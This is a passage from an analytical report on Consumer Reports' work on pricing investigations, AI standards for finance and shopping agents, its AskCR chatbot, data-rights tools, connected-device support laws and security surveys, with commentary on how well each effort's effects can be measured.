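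Officials have since made several inquiries but announced no findings. Reuters reported an FTC investigation on 17 December 2025. Godoy (2026) reports that New York's attorney general asked Instacart on 8 January 2026 whether it was complying with a state law on disclosing algorithmic prices, and that the company told Reuters it was. In March, the House Oversight Committee demanded documents in its *Letter to Instacart* (2026). The letter cites CR's figures in a passage on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices, though the study did not show that this was happening. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the orders are for research and contain no accusations. In December 2025 Instacart had agreed to refund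 $60 million to settle a separate FTC case about delivery charges and subscriptions.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of the Instacart work. CR also thanks Newmark, Ford, Omidyar Network and the Heising-Simons Foundation for general support of its work on privacy, AI and pricing. It credits Newmark in similarly general terms for the Kroger story. CR doesn't mention the October 2024 grant in either acknowledgment.

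### A standard for AI in finance

Hand's *Test AI, Against What?* explains that CR buys its test cars at retail price from dealers who don't know who the buyer is. Nobody can buy an AI lending decision that way, because each applicant gets a decision about their own finances. Testers have also had no agreed list of criteria for a good decision.

Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, which CR was promoting by June 2026, is an attempt at such a list. It covers AI used to decide who gets credit, which claims get paid and which products a customer sees. Hand, now CR's senior director of digital marketplace, led the work and told Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) that it built on the Digital Standard. The two standards have a similar structure. The AI standard's eighth principle says that a company should report serious AI failures to regulators on time and keep records that an examiner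 without technical training can follow.

The standard also requires outcome-based fairness testing, regardless of what federal rules require. This testing compares results across groups, such as how often a model refuses Black and white applicants with similar finances. Checking that a model never receives an applicant's race is not enough, because a postcode can act as a proxy for race. The company holds the records needed for the test, so CR would have to trust the company's figures or recruit applicants itself. Recruiting would limit CR to a small sample, as in the Instacart study.

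The accompanying whitepaper, Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), treats AI as a possible source of market failure and argues for broadening the traditional idea of consumer welfare. It draws on a survey of more than 4,000 Americans and refers to a "trust deficit" and a "priority mismatch" between consumers and the industry. Consumer Reports' *Mapping the Accountability Gap in AI-Powered Financial Services* dates the survey to 2025 and describes it as nationally representative. A survey of that size is good evidence of what people think about AI in finance, but not of whether a bank's model treats them fairly.

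CR does not seem to have graded any product against the standard yet. Between July and mid-October 2026, its Innovation site carried posts on scams, connected devices, heat pumps and a journalism conference, but no new review of AI products like the one on voice cloning.

### Loyal Agents

CR is also trying to write rules for AI agents that shop or manage accounts. Its Loyal Agents project with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab concerns agents that act in the user's interest rather than that of a seller or the agent's maker. CR already had some experience acting for consumers through Permission Slip, its app for sending data requests to companies.

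Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* poses three questions:

- **How can an agent make secure transactions for a consumer?** Existing systems for granting software access to an account, such as OAuth, assume that the software behaves predictably. An AI agent may respond differently to the same instruction, so the project wants new forms of permission that keep a person in control.
- **What legal duties should an agent owe its user?** The model is a fiduciary duty, the obligation of a lawyer or trustee to put the client first.
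- **How can anyone tell whether an agent follows its user's preferences?** A buyer may care more about reliability than price without ever saying so, and the agent has to learn this without steering the buyer's choice.

The partners have published five tasks for a first agent and the order in which they plan to build them. Researching a purchase comes first, since the agent only has to read. Sending feedback, checking an account and buying follow. Returning a product is the hardest, because the agent must check the return window, arrange collection and track the refund. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* says development will start with "happy paths", in which everything works, and will leave out negotiation and dealings with other agents. This is a sensible way to build software, but it tests loyalty poorly because an agent's loyalty matters most when a shop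 refuses a refund or offers the agent's maker a commission.

CR planned working prototypes, benchmarks for loyalty and a set of tests for the agent. After a second workshop, it reported that the partners had begun testing some design patterns. By June 2026, CR's *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* stated that work with Stanford and Princeton researchers had shown that duties such as loyalty and disclosure can become rules for an agent's behaviour. No benchmark scores appear to be public, so outsiders can't judge how well those rules work.

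Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa sent people to the second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. A standard for agents will need such companies to adopt it, but CR may also one day have to give their products failing marks.

### AskCR

CR has its own AI product, AskCR, which answers shoppers' questions. It opened as a beta in June 2024 and left beta ten months later with more than 200,000 users. Consumer Reports' *Two Million Questions in AskCR* counts over two million questions by June 2026, the second million of which took seven months. The figure counts messages, so one person choosing a washing machine may account for several. Members can use the service freely, and new users get three answers without paying.

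AskCR draws on the work of CR's testers, researchers and journalists, and it cites its sources. Its answers can include product cards with laboratory ratings, and users can sort products by any attribute in the test data. It also uses outside sources, such as SkinSAFE, a skincare database developed with Mayo Clinic dermatologists. AskCR therefore has better source material than a chatbot that collects opinions from the open web, but its answers can still be wrong because a language model can misread accurate data.

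Consumer Reports' *Making Conversation* presents AskCR as proof that a nonprofit can build AI responsibly, and says CR checks its answers with automated evaluations and human reviewers. CR does not appear to have published an error rate or an outside audit, though it would probably expect such evidence from a company whose chatbot it was reviewing.

Running AskCR probably makes CR a better judge of AI, because its staff learn firsthand how such systems fail. But AskCR is a benefit of paid membership, so running it also makes CR a competitor, and a bad review of a rival shopping assistant could send customers to CR. The Loyal Agents project adds to this conflict of interest, since its model agent starts by looking up a dishwasher in CR's own ratings. CR can reasonably run AskCR and still investigate voice cloning or credit models, where it sells nothing. If it ever ranks shopping assistants,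 it should have someone else test AskCR alongside them and publish the score.

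## How findings become tools, labels and laws

Bad publicity got Eken to fix its doorbells and Instacart to end its price tests, but it works on one company at a time. To give its findings a more lasting effect than news coverage, CR has also built an app that sends data rights requests, advised on a federal security label and written a model law on support for connected devices. Each year it checks whether manufacturers give people a way to report security flaws.

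### Permission Slip

Anyone who wants to use their rights under California's privacy law has to ask each company separately. Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip’s Next Chapter with DeleteMe* describes people searching for contact forms and sending the same request to dozens or even hundreds of companies. The law's authorized-agent clause offered an alternative, and the 2021 grant from Newmark and Omidyar Network paid for work on that approach.

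In 2022, CR launched Permission Slip, a free app that let users ask a company to stop selling their data, delete it or close their account. The app showed CR's summary of the company's privacy policy, and CR sent the request as the user's agent. Some companies demanded extra proof of identity. Others could refuse if the user lived in a state without a privacy law, although CR found that many complied anyway.

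All this took a lot of staff time, and in 2024 Consumer Reports (CR) added a paid tier, Permission Slip Plus, at $59.99 a year (*Introducing Permission Slip Plus*). For each subscriber, CR told more than 100 data brokers to stop selling the person's data, and its staff pursued up to 25 requests a year with companies whose procedures were too slow for the free service. In *Reflections on Two Years of Operating an Authorized Agent Service*, CR explained that the work had to become "financially sustainable" and that many competitors charged for what it did for free.

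Consumer Reports had counted one million requests by October 2023, more than two million by the launch of Plus, and nearly five million by May 2026. These totals count requests rather than deletions, and CR does not appear to have published how often companies complied. They are also a poor guide to the number of people helped, because one Plus subscription could produce more than 100 requests. At that rate, fewer than 30,000 subscriptions could account for the whole increase after 2024.

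Permission Slip also put CR in the awkward position of testing commercial services that remove people's details from "people search" sites while offering a data removal service of its own. CR left the app out of the comparison because it did not offer comprehensive removal from those sites. But CR did report that opting out by hand seemed to work best, a result that favoured no removal service, including its own.

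On 28 May 2026 CR announced that it was transferring the app to DeleteMe, a company that has removed personal information from the internet for more than a decade. CR expected DeleteMe to take over all operations by July. It does not appear to have published the terms. CR praised DeleteMe's expertise and "singular focus" and did not mention cost, but its explanation of the paid tier two years earlier suggests that cost played a part.

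A grant suits research and app development because both end. An agent service needs staff for as long as it has users, and more staff as it grows. Subscriptions might have paid for them, but CR would have had to keep up with companies that only run such services. On this view, the early funding succeeded because it helped produce a service that a specialist was willing to take over. Users, however, now have a commercial agent instead of a nonprofit one. CR promised in 2024 to keep the free version, but in its 2026 announcement it promised only that the app would remain available.

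### The Data Rights Protocol and Security Planner

CR also worked on how companies receive data rights requests. If every company has its own form, an agent has to learn hundreds of procedures. CR created the Data Rights Protocol, a common technical format that lets agents send requests directly to companies' systems. CR announced version 1.0 on behalf of a consortium in January 2025. That June, it reported a successful end-to-end test on live systems with OneTrust, which sells privacy compliance software.

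OneTrust was a sensible partner because a single supplier can connect many corporate clients. But wide adoption would take much more than one successful test, and CR does not appear to have published how many companies accept requests this way. CR has also given up Permission Slip, the agent that gave it a direct use for the protocol. Adoption may now depend largely on whether DeleteMe and its competitors want to use it.

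Newmark's 2022 grant was partly meant to widen the use of Security Planner, Consumer Reports' free online guide to protecting accounts and devices. Consumer Reports does not appear to have published usage figures for the guide.

### Whether companies obey opt-outs

Companies can ignore the requests they receive. Consumer Reports and researchers at Wesleyan University examined this problem in a study released on 1 April 2025. In its headline announcing the study, Consumer Reports wrote that many companies "may be" ignoring opt-out requests under state privacy laws. The cautious wording is right, because an outsider who opts out can look for signs that a company is still sharing the data, such as advertisements that follow the user to other sites, but can't inspect the company's records of what it sold, which a regulator can demand.

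California has since passed a law to make opting out easier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains that from January 2027 browsers must let users send an opt-out signal to every site they visit. There is no evidence that CR's study led to this law, which addresses a different problem. It will spare people from opting out site by site and may reduce their need for an app like Permission Slip, but a company that ignores requests today could ignore a browser's signal too.

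### The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark

The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark is a federal label for connected devices that pass security tests at an independent laboratory. The FCC introduced the voluntary programme in March 2024, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (2024). In October 2023, when the FCC was starting work, CR published advice on how to build trust in connected devices.

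The label has still not reached shoppers. Stacey Higginbotham, a consultant who works on CR's device-security policy, called it "planned" in *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics*, a CR survey published in October 2026.

A working label could help a buyer choose between two reputable cameras, but a seller like Eken, which gave the FCC a false address, would have little reason to volunteer for testing. The delay leaves room for the label that CR proposed in 2022, though that label would create a conflict of interest.

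### A law on how long support lasts

Manufacturers often stop updating connected devices while people are still using them. Google ended support for its first two generations of Nest thermostats in October 2025, after 14 years, and Belkin did the same for its WeMo products three months later. CR calls unsupported devices that stay online "zombies" because attackers can exploit flaws that nobody will fix and add the devices to botnets.

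CR had good evidence that buyers can't tell when a product's software support will end. Consumer Reports (2026) told California legislators that only three of 21 large appliance brands stated how long they guaranteed software updates. In a national survey in December 2024, 72% of people who had bought smart devices wanted the law to require such a statement. A California State Assembly bill analysis cites similar FTC research, which found that nearly 90% of manufacturers of common connected products gave no support period on their product pages.

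In March 2025 CR introduced a model law, the Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act (Consumer Reports, 2025). It would make manufacturers state a minimum support period before purchase, alert owners when support ends and explain, where possible, how to keep using the device safely. According to Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah*, the period must match how long a buyer could reasonably expect the product to last.

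California came closest to adopting CR's model. Senate Bill 898 drew on it, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Connected consumer products* (2026) describes an amended version of the bill with a five-year minimum, which is generous for a cheap camera but short for a refrigerator.

Business groups opposed the bill, though they said they supported its aim. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in *SB 898 (Weber Pierson) Connected Consumer Products* (2026) that the bill ignored the "iterative nature of modern product lifecycles". CTA, the consumer electronics trade association, objected that the bill did not match federal and international frameworks and that a minimum support period could mislead buyers. The last point has some merit, because a cautious company might promise five years for a product it expects to support for ten, and a shopper could wrongly conclude that the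 product will last no longer than its rivals. But most manufacturers now give shoppers no date at all, and a company that wants credit for ten years of support could promise ten.

The bill passed the state Senate on 27 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Connected consumer products* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026) records that an Assembly committee held it on 13 August. A bill held that late in a two-year session normally dies.

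In May 2026, the New York Assembly's version of the bill was awaiting a final vote, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the "connected consumer product end of life disclosure act"* (2026). FastDemocracy listed the Senate's version as still in committee. No state appears to have enacted the model law.

### State privacy laws

By its own account, CR has done better with privacy legislation, helping to secure California's privacy law in 2018 and then to shape similar laws elsewhere, including one in Oregon. Hazem Salem later used the Oregon law to get his file from Kroger, which helped CR's own investigators.

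In California, CR next co-sponsored Assembly Bill 1542, a ban on selling sensitive data such as people's location and biometrics. CR announced in 2026 that the Legislature had approved the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quotes his objection that a "categorical ban" was "a step too far".

CR opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. It testified at a Senate hearing, and its members sent senators more than 80,000 emails. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. CR counts this among its achievements, but the margin was so wide that the ban would very probably have failed without CR.

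### Whether manufacturers have improved

CR began its yearly survey of manufacturers partly because of the Eken case. When CR's engineers found the doorbell flaws, they couldn't find an address for security reports, so they wrote to Eken's general inboxes. Eken later told CR that the emails must have gone to spam. CR then checked how many other makers of connected devices had a dedicated contact for security researchers. Consumer Reports published the 2024 results in *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* and the next year's results in *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025).

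| Year | Companies | With a security contact | With a formal disclosure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 75 | 72% | 66% |
| 2025 | 75 | 87% | 68% |
| 2026 | 80 | 84% | 66% |

Consumer Reports found that 84% of the companies it checked had an easy-to-find way to report a vulnerability. It searched Google for each company's name and "report a security vulnerability", then looked through the company's privacy policy, terms of service and forums if that failed. It also sent each company a questionnaire. A company can pass this check and still ignore the reports it receives or sell an insecure camera.

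The 2024 and 2025 figures are comparable because CR tracked the same 75 companies in both years. For 2026, it removed some that had closed or changed owners and added others, three of which (Moes, Third Reality and Wulian) had no contact. Higginbotham names only 11 companies without a contact, which would put the share with one at 86%, but by either figure the total did not rise after 2025.

The companies that CR already tracked did slightly better than the total suggests. Ten of them lacked a contact in 2025 and eight in 2026. Genie's maker and the sprinkler company Orbit had added one, while Rachio, another sprinkler company, had joined the list of companies without one. The lock maker Level was no longer on that list, but it may have left the survey because Assa Abloy had bought it.

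Formal disclosure programmes, which set out how a company handles a report and often promise not to sue the researcher, showed no comparable gain. Their number rose from 51 to 53, but the sample grew faster, so their share fell slightly. Higginbotham writes that CR is seeing more of these programmes and that companies are responding to researchers more quickly. The change in response times is hard to judge, because only 25 companies answered CR in 2026, against 52 the year before, and CR filled some of the gaps from published policies.

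CR has direct evidence that it changed some companies' behaviour. In 2024, three companies told CR, on condition of anonymity, that its inquiries had led them to create or improve their disclosure policies. In 2025, several more confirmed that they had added a contact after CR published its first results.

British rules in force since April 2024 require makers of connected products to provide a way to report vulnerabilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act added mandatory reporting in September 2026, and Higginbotham suggests that Genie's maker and Orbit may have been responding to it.

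A much larger survey, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), also found improvement, from a far lower base. The researchers found a security contact at 40.5% of 491 manufacturers worldwide in 2025, up from 35.6% in 2024 and 9.7% in 2018. The share that also gave a timetable for handling reports more than doubled in 2024, and the researchers thought the British rules might be the reason. Some companies' new policies referred to those rules by name.

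Between 2024 and 2025, the share of companies with a contact rose by 15 percentage points among those CR tracks and by five points worldwide. CR's letters may explain some of the difference. But CR mostly tracks well-known brands, which are more likely to sell in Britain and to have lawyers watching for new rules. A fairer test would compare the companies CR wrote to with similar companies that sell in the same countries but didn't get a letter. Panesar and colleagues publish their full data, so CR could make this comparison without another survey.

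### The Consumer Cyber Readiness Report

CR also surveys the public about online threats and publishes the results each year with Aspen Digital and the Global Cyber Alliance, a cybersecurity nonprofit. For Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), the research organisation NORC interviewed 4,682 American adults in March and April. Of these, 91% had at some time encountered a cyberattack or digital scam attempt. The most common kinds were unexpected spam messages, reported by 78%, and suspect links or attachments, reported by 77%. Only 17% had lost money, including 7% who got it back, and the median loss was $235.

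Two years earlier, the Aspen Institute's *2024 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2024) found that "nearly half" had encountered an attack or scam attempt. The reported share had almost doubled by 2026, but much of that increase is probably due to a change in the questions, since the 2026 survey counted any unexpected spam message from a stranger. The share who had lost money was one in ten in 2024, and Aspen Digital's *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025) found no change a year later. The apparent sharp rise to 17% in 2026 may be partly due to the inclusion of people who recovered their money.

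None of these figures can measure the lab's effect. Anyone who has ever received a scam message will still count next year, however good CR's advice is. The number of attempts depends mainly on scammers, and most of the common attempts arrive by email or text and don't need an insecure camera or router. To measure its effect, CR would have to follow people who used Security Planner and similar people who didn't, then compare how many in each group lost money or had an account taken over.
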